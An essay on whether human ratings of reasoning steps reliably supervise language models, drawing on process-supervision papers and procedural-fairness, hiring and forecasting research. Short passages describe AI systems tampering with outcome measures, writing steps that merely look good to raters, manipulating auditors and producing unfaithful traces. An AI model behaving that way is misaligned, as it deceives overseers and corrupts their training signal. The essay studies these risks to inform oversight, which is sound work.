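# Whether human judgments of reasoning are a reliable signal for process supervision

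## What process supervision asks of human judgment

Process supervision trains an AI model using people's judgments of the separate steps in its reasoning, so that the model becomes more likely to write steps like the ones they approved. The usual alternative, outcome supervision, depends only on whether the final result is right or good. Developers apply both mainly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can write out intermediate steps before they answer. This written text is called the reasoning trace, and the people who judge it, called raters, may be paid labellers, experts or ordinary users. Process supervision can be no better than the raters' judgments, so a developer who wants to use it needs to know what a person can tell from reading a trace.

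### A right answer by a wrong step

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) define a trace error as at least one wrong step in a solution whose final answer is right. They reprint one model's solution, picked as an example of a bad one, to this problem: Tyrion puts on a new face mask twice per outing and has three outings a day, so how many masks does he use in two days? The model first multiplies three outings by two masks and correctly gets six masks a day. It then multiplies six by two and gets twelve, which is the correct answer, but its reason for multiplying is the nonsensical claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

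Outcome supervision compares the final answer, twelve, with the answer key and rewards the whole solution, including the step that makes no sense. Under process supervision, a rater reads the steps and labels each one, here "correct" and then "incorrect", and training discourages the second step. Uesato and colleagues care about trace errors because an answer key doesn't catch them. Anyone with the key can discard solutions with wrong answers, but a faulty explanation that reaches the right answer will pass, and a pupil who reads it will learn something false.

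People cannot read everything a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the human labels and score new solutions. An outcome reward model scores whole solutions, and a process reward model scores steps. The simplest use of the scores is best-of-N selection, in which developers sample N solutions to a problem and keep the one with the highest score. In the OpenAI study *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each of its steps is correct. Suppose a process reward model gives Tyrion's two steps 0.98 and 0.30, and gives the steps of a clean solution 0.98 and 0.95. Tyrion's solution scores about 0.29 and the clean one about 0.93, so the clean one is kept. A perfect outcome reward model would rate the two equally. The scores can also serve as rewards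 in reinforcement learning, which changes the model so that its solutions score higher. In both uses, a rater's habits, good and bad, affect many solutions that no rater sees.

### Why judge the process at all

Human raters seem needlessly expensive where a machine can check the result. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the large gains that reinforcement learning on checkable answers has brought in mathematics and code. But many tasks that matter in practice have no such check. *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) argues for judging the process in those tasks. It came from Ought, the organisation that built the research assistant Elicit.

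Stuhlmüller and Byun start from the premise that when we can't judge work by its outcome, the main alternative is to judge whether it was done the right way. People already do this. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment plan and its modules were well understood. Archaeologists trust a date for the first stone tools because they can reason about the age of the surrounding sediment, which they estimate from the record of the earth's magnetic polarity in the sediment's minerals. Stuhlmüller and Byun also sketch how someone might decide whether to take iron supplements. The person would clarify the question, search for studies, keep randomised trials (or analyses that pool them) that tested similar people and have a tolerable risk of bias, and then combine the results. A reader can assess each step without waiting years to see what the supplements do.

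Advocates of process supervision claim two advantages for it. First, it can be used on tasks whose results come too late or cost too much to collect, such as forecasts over decades, public policy and research on AI safety itself. Second, it removes the measure of results that a system could cheat on. Any such measure only stands in for what people want, and a capable enough system may find it easier to corrupt the measure, for instance by tampering with a sensor, than to do the job. Uesato and colleagues reach a similar rule of thumb, which is to supervise outcomes when a reliable and complete measure of them exists and to supervise the process otherwise.

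Process supervision is therefore most wanted where its labels are hardest to check, because the person auditing the raters lacks the result too. The two best-known experiments, on school arithmetic and competition mathematics, do not settle whether raters can judge reasoning without a known result, since the raters in both could see the correct final answer. Even in the telescope example, the engineers' confidence in the plan drew on a long history of smaller results, because engineers understand a module partly from having tested modules. Someone rating a thirty-year policy forecast has far fewer such results to draw on.

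Process supervision also requires evaluators with enough expertise to judge each step. Uesato and colleagues point out that a computer can optimise a chip's layout against measured power use and area, but judging the layout process step by step would take detailed knowledge of chip design. Yang and colleagues add that human evaluation gets more costly as traces lengthen, and that evaluators may need a model's help to find errors near the limit of expert ability. Stuhlmüller and Byun would answer that long tasks have to be broken into short ones that are meaningful on their own and that people can demonstrate and judge. They call this "the fundamental problem to solve", and the case for process supervision in the hardest domains depends on solving it.

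### Two methods under one name

Researchers use "process supervision" to mean two different things. In step labelling, as in the mask problem, a rater reads a trace and marks which steps are correct. In advance approval, a supervisor judges the model's proposed action before it is carried out, and the model learns from that judgment alone.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, describes approval in advance, which he pieced together in a long exchange with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The model works for a while in a sealed environment, where it can't contact people or send data out. Then it proposes an action in the world, such as sending a particular email. On a small fraction of these occasions, the supervisors freeze everything and assess how reasonable the proposal looks, without executing it. Their assessment is the only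 training signal, and it adjusts only what the model did since its previous proposal. The results of sending the email play no part in training. The supervisors also don't have to see the model's reasoning. The model could brainstorm inscrutably for five hours and then propose one email, so the supervisors may be judging a step in a plan without any readable trace of the reasoning behind it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, formalised and tested this idea at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action $a$ in situation $s_i$ that maximises

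$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\text{all later rewards}\right],$$

whereas MONA favours the action that maximises

$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The later rewards have dropped out, and a human forecast stands in their place. In a discussion below the post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah that introduced the paper, one of its authors confirmed that this is the idea Byrnes had described.

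The same researchers distinguish MONA from step labelling because, when step labels serve as rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning, later rewards still reinforce earlier steps. The model then has an incentive to write steps that look good and set up a high score later, in ways the rater may not notice. So a developer can have excellent step labels and still be training partly on outcomes.

The two methods also require different kinds of judgment. Labeling a step means assessing reasoning the model has already written, while approving an action in advance means predicting how useful it will be. Farquhar and colleagues describe two ways to make that prediction. In the stricter one, the overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task personally. This is safe but limits the model to plans the overseer could carry out. In the looser one, the overseer asks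 how useful the action would be if the model continued the task. They expect the looser one to be the right choice in many cases, because evaluating a plan is easier than producing and executing one.

Byrnes doubts that human auditors can judge a model's proposals well enough. He imagines a model designing an aeroplane that proposes to email the bolt supplier about the temperature at which the factory tempers its steel. To know whether this is a good idea, the auditor would need to understand the state of the design, some aerospace engineering and some metallurgy. Because the model is optimising only for the auditor's approval, the auditor must also be able to distinguish the proposal that moves the project forward from thousands that merely look sensible. Byrnes also predicts that explanations written for auditors will drift towards manipulation. He assumes a particular design for future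 AI and warns that his argument may not carry over to language models. When a commenter raised a related worry with the MONA researchers, one of them replied that mistaken approvals should produce a somewhat inefficient agent, one that clicks the wrong link on a restaurant's website and then has to go back. That seems right for restaurant bookings, where the overseer sees the mistake at the next step, but it does not help much with the bolt email, where a mistake may take much longer to show.

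### Four questions behind one label

Whichever method a developer chooses, a rater who marks a step as good may be answering any of four questions. Tyrion's second step gets a different answer to each:

- Is the step correct? Not as written, since a day does not contain two days.
- Does it help? Yes. The problem calls for multiplying by two, and doing so leads to twelve.
- Does it seem acceptable? A charitable reader takes the sentence for a slip of wording and moves on. A teacher preparing a worksheet would not.
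- Is it what the model really did? Nobody can tell from the text.

The correctness of a reasoning step and its helpfulness often differ. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a benchmark in which 51.8% of the solutions with correct answers to olympiad-level mathematics problems had invalid traces. Models also commonly make true statements that don't advance the solution. The term "process reward model" obscures this difference because, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes, some researchers define it as a predictor of step correctness and others as a predictor of whether the solution will end up right. A program can easily measure helpfulness in the second sense without human raters by continuing the solution many times from a given step and counting how often it reaches the known answer, but a high count does not show that the step is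 correct.

Instructions to raters often combine the questions. Uesato and colleagues asked raters to find the first step that either states something incorrect or makes the right solution unreachable unless the model undoes it. The mask step states something incorrect, but the model can still reach the right solution without undoing it. Lightman and colleagues told labellers to mark a step positive if it was appropriate in context, reasonable, correct, easy to verify and a move towards the solution. A step with all of these qualities except progress was neutral, and everything else was negative. Under that rule, a true step whose calculation is hard to check gets the same label as a false one. (Their main text describes "neutral" differently, as a label for steps that are subtly misleading, or valid but poor suggestions.) There are good reasons to discourage steps that nobody can check, but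 the scores of a reward model trained on such labels are not estimates of correctness alone.

Acceptability is the loosest of the four. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* presents training a model towards a chain of thought "endorsed by humans" as a benefit of the method. But endorsement depends on who is judging, and people differ. Lee and Hockenmaier mention a trivial step, that a part of something is present in that thing, which one group of annotators marked as necessary to an argument and another as unnecessary.

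Faithfulness is the degree to which a written trace reflects what produced the answer. (Some authors use the word for a trace's consistency with the problem and with its own earlier steps, which is closer to correctness.) *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) treats a trace's validity and its faithfulness as separate things to evaluate. They need to be separate because most of the computation happens inside the network. *State over Tokens* (2025) gathers evidence that a trace can read like a sound derivation while leaving out factors that shaped the answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025), people asked which steps influenced later ones were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. A rater can therefore be very good at judging whether a step is correct and still have almost no idea whether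 the model used it.

### Agreement and validity

Agreement is how often raters give the same verdict on the same step. Validity is how accurately their verdicts answer the intended question, which must be chosen beforehand from the four. (Lee and Hockenmaier use "validity" to mean the logical soundness of a step.) Agreement is much easier to measure because it requires only a second rater, whereas validity requires some independent knowledge of the truth.

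Low agreement between raters proves that some of their labels are wrong, but high agreement proves very little about whether the labels are right. Suppose two raters label steps as correct or incorrect and disagree on a fraction $d$ of them. Exactly one rater is wrong on each disputed step, so their average error rate is at least $d/2$. If they disagree on 20% of steps, their average accuracy cannot exceed 90%. Raters can also agree and both be wrong, as when two charitable readers mark Tyrion's incorrect second step as correct.

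Developers have tested for both agreement and validity. Uesato and colleagues checked agreement by having two people label a fifth of the solutions they collected for training and dropping annotators who agreed poorly with others. In their evaluation of the model with the fewest trace errors, the measured error rate depended on how they combined the ratings. It was 6.8% if one rater's objection was enough and 0.0% if both raters had to object. Lightman and colleagues admitted only labellers who matched the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions. This is closer to a check on validity, provided the researchers' labels were right. Researchers can usually label mathematics correctly, but it is much less clear who could provide the correct labels for a policy forecast or a research plan.

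Outside AI, the largest body of work on how people judge a process separately from its result is the research on procedural fairness, which is how fair people consider the way a decision was made. Psychologists and legal scholars have studied it since the 1970s in courts, workplaces and dealings with the police. This research is relevant to process supervision because it shows which features of a procedure win people's approval, and whether they still approve when they also know the result. The comparison is imperfect because participants in those studies often have a stake in the decision, while a rater usually has none. The participants are also judging fairness, which is closer to acceptability than to correctness, but a rater who cannot check a step has little to go on except how acceptable it seems.

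## When people judge a procedure apart from its result

People accept a decision more readily when they think the procedure behind it was fair, even if the decision goes against them. Psychologists call this the fair process effect, and it is the central finding of research on procedural fairness. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviews three decades of that research.

In the 1980s New Jersey tried to clear a backlog of civil cases by sending car-accident suits worth up to $15,000 to a short, informal arbitration hearing. The hearing was compulsory, but either side could reject the verdict and go to trial. Cases then took longer to finish. Few of them would have reached trial anyway, and the hearings mostly replaced private settlements, whose share fell from 92% to 45%. Litigants wanted a hearing, and the motive they cited most often was to "tell my side of the story", which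 they rated above winning the case or keeping costs down.

### How large the effect is

Litigants in a federal arbitration scheme, with courts in nine states, also had to choose between accepting the arbitrator's award and going to trial. The psychologist Allan Lind and his colleagues compared how well the perceived fairness of the procedure and the size of the award predicted that choice. MacCoun gives the path coefficients as .47 for perceived fairness and .20 for the size of the award. A standardised path coefficient is the average change in one variable, in standard deviations, when a predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other predictors stay the same. This is better evidence than a survey answer because accepting an award has consequences.

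The effect is weaker on some other kinds of behaviour. In a Californian survey of people's encounters with legal authorities, acceptance of the result was associated far more strongly with trust in the authority (.46) and fair treatment (.32) than with the fairness of the result (.09). For compliance, the coefficients dropped to .12, .06 and .07. The researchers attributed this to people also complying out of fear of punishment.

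MacCoun warns against using such numbers to judge whether process or result matters more to people. A variable that researchers measure badly, or that barely varies in the sample, gets a small coefficient however much people care about it. Most of the field data are also correlational, and a litigant who was pleased for some other reason may have rated the hearing more favorably. But experiments that vary the procedure and hold the result constant also find the effect, so there is little doubt that it exists.

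### What people look for in a procedure

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker, who began this research in the 1970s, analysed procedures by who has process control, which is influence over the evidence and arguments, and who has decision control, which is influence over the final decision. Two people who bargain directly keep both. In mediation they hand some process control to a third party but can still refuse the deal. In an adversarial trial they give up the decision but keep control of their own case. In an inquisitorial procedure they give up both to an official who gathers the evidence and rules on it. Thibaut and Walker described several such procedures to American students, leaving out words like "judge" and "lawyer", and a strong majority called the adversarial one the fairest. Later studies found the same in European countries with inquisitorial courts.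 People will apparently let someone else decide if they can put their case first, an opportunity researchers call "voice".

Gerald Leventhal proposed a longer list of criteria in 1980: consistency, lack of bias, accuracy, correctability, representativeness and ethicality. Tyler tested both schemes in *What Is Procedural Justice?*. He interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone in 1984 and analysed the 652 who had had more than superficial dealings with the police or the courts in the previous year. Nearly half of them had called the police for help, and most of the others had gone to court or been stopped by the police. Tyler estimated how much each criterion contributed to people's judgments of whether the procedure was fair, holding the other criteria constant.

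| Leventhal's criterion | Meaning | Question in the Chicago interviews | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Similar treatment across people and over time | How did your result and treatment compare with the past, with your expectations and with other people's? | .04 (not significant) |
| Lack of bias | No favouritism | How hard did the authorities try to be fair? | .30 |
| | | Did they lie or do anything improper? | .23 |
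| | | Did your race, sex or age affect your treatment, or did they favour one side? | .07 |
| Accuracy | Decisions of objectively high quality | Did they get the information they needed and bring the problem into the open? | .17 |
| Correctability | Chances to put wrong decisions right | Do you know of an agency you could have complained to? | .14 |
| Representativeness | A part in the process for those it affects | Could you present your case, and did you influence the decision? | .17 |
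| Ethicality | General standards of fairness and morality | Were they polite, and did they show concern for your rights? | .21 |

Seven of these eight measures contributed independently to perceived fairness, and all eight together accounted for 69% of its variation. The favourability of a result correlated with judgments of fairness at only .34 on average, so the respondents were not simply judging the procedure by how they had fared.

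The heaviest weights are on officials' motives and manner, meaning whether they tried to be fair, were honest and were polite. The accuracy question comes closest to what a developer wants from a rater, but it measured people's impression that the police or the judge had gathered enough information. Nobody compared the decisions with the facts. The weight for correctability is hard to explain, because knowing where to complain correlated at .04 with perceived fairness and hardly at all with the other criteria, so its regression weight should also be near zero.

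The result for consistency is surprising, because four earlier studies had ranked it first among Leventhal's criteria. Tyler suggests that consistency matters more in disputes, which made up only 18% of his cases. Another reason may be that people need something to compare their treatment with, and only a third of the respondents knew of a recent experience of a friend, relative or neighbour. A rater who sees one solution at a time similarly has little to compare it with.

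The weights varied more with the situation than with the person. Tyler tested whether they differed between situations, such as courts and police or good and bad results, and 16 of 48 comparisons were significant. When he compared people by characteristics such as education, race, sex and income, 5 of 64 were significant, about what chance would produce. People in court cared more about the quality of the decision than people dealing with the police did. If raters are similar, a developer can't assume that the same raters will judge a research plan by the standards they apply to arithmetic.

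### Why voice makes a procedure seem fair

Thibaut and Walker thought people value voice because it improves their chances of a good result. Lind and Tyler later argued that people mainly take it as a sign of respect. On their account, people feel like full members of the group when an authority listens to them, and this matters to them whether or not they win.

The two explanations lead to different predictions when voice cannot change the outcome. Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested this in a 1990 experiment that MacCoun describes at length. An experimenter set the workload for students in a simulated job. One group had no say. Another group heard a demanding provisional schedule, gave their opinions and then got an easier one. A third group heard that the demanding schedule was final, gave their opinions anyway and got that same schedule. Those who spoke after the decision still rated the procedure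 fairer than those who never spoke, and they felt more in control, although they had no control. The students who spoke before the decision gave the highest ratings, but they also got an easier schedule, so voice may not explain all of the difference.

This argument has a gap, because people who speak after a "final" decision often suspect that speaking might still help. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, therefore asked people directly what they expected. The researchers had 129 students list uses for a cardboard box and told them that the more creative half would win five dollars. Some students then argued in writing that their answers were creative. The others were told that the experimenter was skipping this usual step, and wrote about their home towns. All the students rated the procedure before learning who had won.

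Students who had voice were more confident of winning, by about half a point on a standardised scale, even though half of the participants had to lose. They also rated the procedure fairer, at 6.88 against 6.48 on an eight-point scale. But expecting to win did not account for the fairness ratings, since the two were almost uncorrelated (.035).

A further experiment with 355 people added a measure of how valued they felt. Feeling valued helped explain why people with voice gave higher ratings than people the experimenter had openly refused it, but not the smaller gap between people with voice and people who had never heard that voice was possible. This favours the respect account, though not decisively, because participants rated how valued they felt and how fair the procedure was in the same questionnaire. The two answers correlated at .67, so the questions may partly have measured the same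 thing.

Neither explanation applies easily to someone marking a proof, who has no case to win and no standing at stake. But the rater does receive a justification, in the form of a written reasoning trace. Bies, in *Beyond 'Voice'*, points to evidence that a decision maker's justification affects judgments of procedural fairness independently of voice. This smaller body of work is therefore closer to the rater's situation than the better-known experiments on voice.

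### When the result gets in

Process and result also affect each other's influence. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, found the same pattern again and again in a review of 45 independent samples, from courtrooms, layoffs, pay freezes and laboratories. Let $P$ be 1 for a fair procedure and 0 for an unfair one, and let $O$ be 1 for a good result and 0 for a bad one. Someone's reaction to the decision is then roughly

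$$R = a + bP + cO - dPO,$$

with $b$, $c$ and $d$ all positive. A fair procedure improves the reaction by $b$ when the result is bad but only by $b-d$ when it is good. In other words, people care most about how a decision was made when they dislike it. One of the experiments measured theft. Students did clerical work and then had a chance to take more money than they had earned, and they stole the most when the experimenter had both underpaid them and treated them unfairly.

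The review shows that the pattern is common but not how strong it is. Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe in detail only the studies that found a significant interaction on at least one main measure. In a footnote, they mention several studies that found no interaction and a few that found the reverse. They did not pool the results statistically because the studies measured such different things.

$R$ is mostly a reaction to the whole decision, such as commitment to an employer or willingness to accept an award. After a good result, a person may care less about the procedure and still describe it accurately. Two experiments from 1996 separated how people judge a procedure from how much weight they give it. People rated the fairness of a procedure either before or after learning its result. Knowing the result did not change what they meant by a fair procedure, but people who already knew it gave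 their fairness rating less weight when they evaluated the decision maker.

If that carries over to AI, it is a reason to ask raters for verdicts on separate steps and not for one overall score, since in an overall score a known answer can crowd out what the rater noticed about the reasoning. (Whether a known answer also shifts the verdict on a step is the problem of outcome bias.)

People also judge a procedure differently when choosing it than when looking back on it. MacCoun cites work by Tyler, Huo and Lind in which people choosing in advance wanted whatever would get them the best result, while people looking back judged by how well the authority had treated them. He suspects that some of the later judgments were attempts to come to terms with the result, though he also allows that people overestimate their self-interest beforehand. Step labelling is done after the reasoning, so evidence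 that people do it well is not evidence that they are good at giving approval in advance, or vice versa.

Lind and Kees van den Bos explain much of this with fairness heuristic theory. People want to know whether they can trust an authority. They go by the procedure when they can't see the result, and need it less once they have seen the result. In laboratory experiments, voice had a smaller effect when people learned the result first, when they knew what others had received, and when they already knew whether the authority was trustworthy. MacCoun doubts that these conditions are common outside the laboratory, but they are common in process supervision because a developer decides whether raters see the answer. On this theory, raters without the answer would rely most on how the procedure looks. Because they would be using its appearance as a substitute for the missing result, their judgments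 couldn't also serve as an independent check.

### When people already know the right answer

People who are strongly convinced of what the result should be can disregard the procedure altogether. In *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, Skitka and Houston (2001) gave 136 students one of twelve versions of a newspaper report about a murder trial. The versions differed in whether the police and the court had acted properly, whether the jury convicted, and what the reader knew about the defendant's guilt. In some versions, the defendant had bragged to friends about the killing without the police knowing. In others, a friend of his had done the bragging, and in the rest, people close to the investigation disagreed about who was guilty.

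Readers who knew whether the defendant was guilty called the trial's result fair if the verdict was correct and unfair if it wasn't, whether or not the procedure had been proper. Procedure affected readers' judgments only when guilt was unclear. In a follow-up study, readers thought a guilty man's death equally fair whether a court sentenced him to die or vigilantes killed him. Skitka and Houston call this kind of moral conviction about the outcome a moral mandate. They also predicted that people who see a verdict they believe is wrong will then look for flaws in the procedure.

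With about eleven readers per version, the trial experiment could have missed a small effect of procedure, but other work points the same way. In *Morality and justice*, a review, Skitka, Bauman and Mullen (2008) concluded that when strong moral convictions are at stake, the result shapes perceived fairness and acceptance more than the procedure does. In *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns*, Skitka and Mullen (2008) replied to critics that people's views of the procedure before a decision had little or no effect on their later judgments of fairness and acceptance. They granted that those early views sometimes predicted how people rated the procedure afterwards. MacCoun is not sure how far the effect extends. Litigants presumably care about their own verdicts at least as much as students care about an invented trial, yet both winners and losers respond to how the court treats them.

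A rater with an answer key resembles the reader who has overheard the confession. The mechanism may well be different, since few people have moral convictions about arithmetic. But Skitka and Houston's readers had no stake in the case and judged it from a written account, which makes them more like raters than almost any other participants in this research.

### Fair-seeming procedure as a tool

MacCoun calls procedural fairness a "double-edged sword" because an authority can make a procedure look fair without making it fair. He describes a settlement conference where the lawyers agreed on terms while their clients were absent. The plaintiff's lawyer worried that his client would refuse because she wanted her day in court. So the judge put on his robe, as if for a trial, and had her tell her story from the witness chair of an otherwise empty courtroom. She then agreed to the settlement. An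 insurance executive once asked MacCoun and a colleague how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal so that fewer customers would contest their claims.

The workload experiment supports the same point under controlled conditions, since the students thought better of a procedure that openly ignored their input. Lind, Kanfer and Earley expected the effect to be at least as common where a decision maker hides that nobody's input counts. MacCoun notes that accepting what one can't change may be healthy, and he does not conclude that people are foolish about procedure. He proposes that researchers measure separately which features of a procedure lead people to believe in it and which affect the result.

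The same check is possible for reasoning traces. A developer could find out which features of a step win approval, such as an orderly layout or a stated reason, and then test whether those features are related to the step being correct. If they aren't, people are responding to how the step is presented.

### From litigants to raters

Most people in these studies were judging decisions made about themselves, and there is evidence that people who judge someone else's case, as raters do, weigh things differently.

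In one set of experiments, state appellate judges and then state trial judges read a fictional appeal. Federal agents at an airport had searched a passenger's luggage after a machine detected stress in his voice. Some judges read that the agents were polite and let the man explain himself, while others read that they were rude and did not let him explain. The search turned up either a pistol or something less serious, such as a marijuana cigarette. Judges were more inclined to uphold the conviction when the search did more for public safety, because they thought its result was fairer. Once they knew what the agents had found, there was no sign that the agents' conduct affected their decisions.

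Judges differ from students in age and outlook, so the researchers also randomly assigned students to imagine themselves as an authority or a subordinate in a similar case, a search of a student's room. Those playing authorities gave more weight to what the search found, while those playing subordinates gave more weight to how it was done. The pattern appeared even before there was a result to judge, when New York restaurant managers and employees assessed a proposed rule to prevent hepatitis. Under the rule, staff would either sign a promise to wash their hands or have someone watch them do it. Respectful treatment affected the employees' judgments of fairness but not the managers', who cared more about whether the rule would work.

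None of these experiments isolates a true bystander. The "subordinates" in the student experiment included people who imagined reading about the case in the campus newspaper. People who handle other people's cases also don't all think like judges. MacCoun reports that lawyers and their clients weighed much the same features of arbitration, and that both put quality of treatment above money. Still, a paid rater is probably closer to the appellate judge, who reviews someone else's conduct on paper, than to the passenger. Raters should therefore be less swayed by courtesy, more interested in whether the reasoning works, and more swayed by knowing the answer.

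Some of Leventhal's criteria apply well to reasoning steps. In the plan for deciding whether to use iron supplements, a model searches for trials, keeps the good ones and combines their results. Consistency means that if the model drops one trial because it wasn't randomised, it drops every other trial that wasn't randomised. Accuracy means it reports each trial's numbers correctly. Correctability means it states its rule for excluding trials and shows its calculation, so a reader who finds a mistake can fix it without starting again. Someone can check all of this without knowing whether the supplements will help, though checking accuracy requires reading the trial reports.

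Lack of bias carries over in part. A reader can notice that a model has discarded only the unfavourable trials, but not whether it was trying to be fair, which mattered most in Chicago. Representativeness loses most of its meaning, since a calculation has no parties with a case to state. Dignity and standing have no counterpart, since the courtesy of a trace has no bearing on whether its steps are right.

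In Tyler's interviews, people relied more on effort, honesty and politeness than on the criteria that translate best to reasoning traces. Of those criteria, consistency had no reliable weight, accuracy had a moderate one, and the weight for correctability is doubtful. In a trace, the only evidence of effort, honesty or politeness is the wording, so asking only whether a step seems reasonable lets raters judge it by its wording. It is safer to ask whether the step treats similar cases alike, whether it matches its source, and whether a reader could find and undo an error in it.

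Unlike paid labellers, users who ask a model for advice about their own health or money are personally affected by the reasoning they rate. The findings about respect and being heard therefore apply to them fairly directly. A developer who pools their ratings with those of paid labellers is combining judgments that may rest on different criteria.

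## Whether procedures people approve of give better decisions

Process supervision works only if people tend to approve of reasoning that leads to good results. Researchers have studied both approval and results in courts, hiring, forecasting and intelligence analysis, so a developer can check how closely the two are correlated when people judge other people. When the two are correlated, the correlation is usually modest, and it can disappear once people start trying to win approval. In one forecasting tournament, the group that tried to win approval wrote the highest-rated explanations but made the least accurate forecasts.

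### Courts

Thibaut and Walker, who found that most people think adversarial procedure is the fairest, also tested how it affects the evidence. They gave participants in a simulated case a pool of facts, then compared the facts presented at the trial with the whole pool. The selection was more biased when each party had a representative than when a neutral third party assembled the evidence. MacCoun also cites a 1980 experiment by Sheppard and Vidmar, in which witnesses' answers favoured the side that had called them more under adversarial questioning than under inquisitorial questioning.

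A biased selection of facts can still lead to a correct verdict. Two opponents may find facts that a single official would not look for, and some economic models of litigation therefore predict fewer errors under adversarial procedure, at a higher cost. In 1975 Thibaut and Walker argued that adversarial procedure was better at establishing facts and resisting bias, but in 1978 they recommended inquisitorial procedure for disputes about truth and adversarial procedure for conflicts of interest. MacCoun doubts that real cases divide so neatly. However, whether a reasoning step is correct is a fairly pure dispute about truth, and for such disputes Thibaut and Walker's later recommendation was inquisitorial procedure, the less popular of the two.

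People's impressions of a procedure's accuracy can't settle whether it gives better decisions. Citizens surveyed by MacCoun and Tyler thought the traditional twelve-person jury was more accurate than a judge alone, but nobody checked this against the verdicts. Such impressions may also depend on the result. In *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff*, Sevier (2014) found that litigants' views of how much truth and justice the adversarial system produced depended heavily on how the dispute ended, while their views of the inquisitorial system did not.

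New Jersey's arbitration programme is a clearer case of people approving of a procedure despite its results, although the results were speed and cost, not correctness. Litigants valued the hearings even though their cases took longer. MacCoun grants that the programme failed if efficiency was all that mattered, but adds that litigants were choosing something they wanted and could not get from a private settlement. That is a good defence of the hearings, but it would not apply to reasoning traces. If raters prefer longer traces that are no more often right, the extra length only adds to the developer's costs.

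### Hiring

A hiring method's predictive validity is the correlation between how well candidates do on it and how well they later do the job. *Applicant reactions in selection* (Anderson, Salgado and Hülsheger, 2010) combined 38 samples from 17 countries to compare how applicants felt about ten methods. Applicants liked interviews and work samples (in which they do part of the job) best. CVs, cognitive tests, references and personality questionnaires came next, and honesty tests, personal contacts and handwriting analysis came last. Methods that applicants liked better also tended to have higher predictive validity, and the correlation was strong.

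This is the most encouraging result from any of the four settings, but it is based on only ten methods. One or two at the extremes, such as handwriting analysis, could account for much of the correlation. Applicants also preferred the methods that employers use most widely, so familiarity may partly explain their preferences.

The meta-analysis *Applicant Reactions to Selection Procedures* suggests why approval and validity might go together. Applicants' reactions to a method correlated at .50 with how relevant to the job it looked and at .54 with how well they thought it predicted performance. They approve of methods that look valid, which works well when a method's appearance is a good guide to its validity. A work sample looks relevant because it contains some of the work. Interviews are harder to judge by appearance. Applicants rated them highest of all, at 3.84 against 3.63 for work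 samples, but that rating doesn't separate loose conversations from interviews with fixed questions and a scoring guide, which generally predict performance better.

These correlations also compare whole methods, so they show that applicants can tell a work sample from handwriting analysis but not whether they can tell a well-run work sample from a badly run one. A rater needs to judge how well a method was carried out, because nearly all the solutions a developer collects for a mathematics problem use the same general method of writing out steps.

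### Rated reasoning and right answers

In *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023) tested that skill directly. Their work was part of CREATE, a programme of the American intelligence research agency IARPA to find ways to help analysts write better-reasoned reports. Teams of volunteers had 48 hours to solve 17 problems, which ranged from syllogisms to working out where someone had taken a photograph. They produced 279 written rationales, averaging 162 words. Raters then saw a problem with two of the rationales and, without being told which answer was more accurate, chose the team that had justified its answer better.

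The 218 novice raters, all online workers, chose the rationale with the more accurate answer 62.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Six experts who had taught logic did so 74.4% of the time, but they rated only nine of the problems, mostly close to their field. When the researchers compared the two groups on those nine problems, novices scored 66% and experts 76%. Pairs of novices agreed on 71% of their choices, and pairs of experts on 81%.

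The averages hide large differences between problems. On one critical-reasoning question, novices picked the more accurate side 87% of the time and experts 96%. On another, novices picked it 36% of the time, although most of the teams had answered the question correctly. Experts did worst on a problem about a game show with two groups of 100 people. In group A, 20% have a flying licence, and in group B, 60% do. The task was to find the probability that someone drawn at random from the 200, who has no licence, belongs to group A.

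Group A has 80 people without a licence and group B has 40, so the answer is 80/120, or 67%. One team wrote this out in a few lines. Another team introduced Bayes' theorem, defined its symbols and calculated

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.4} = 25\%.$$

The arithmetic is right, but it gives the probability for someone who *has* a licence. Only 7% of the answers to this problem were correct. Novices chose the more accurate rationale 52% of the time. Experts did so 44% of the time, about two standard errors below chance. Marcoci and colleagues point out that raters had little good reasoning to find because so few answers were right. Another possibility is that experts gave credit for the formal method without checking what it was used to calculate, but nobody tested this.

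Raters could read each team's answer and could have solved many of the problems themselves, so some of their success may come from recognising the right answer and choosing whichever rationale led to it. That would help a developer only if the raters can solve the problems being rated.

A rationale's length also predicted the accuracy of its answer fairly well. The share of comparisons a rationale won correlated with accuracy at .41 when experts judged and .34 when novices did. Judging by word count alone would have given a correlation of .27.

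People judging a forecast can't recognise the right answer, because nobody knows it yet. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) trained a program to detect one good habit, looking up how often similar events have happened before. They didn't ask raters for their approval. One question in their data was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile within about three months in 2019. Of two forecasters' rationales, only the one noting that the last such launch had been in 2017 showed the habit. The other reasoned about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored.

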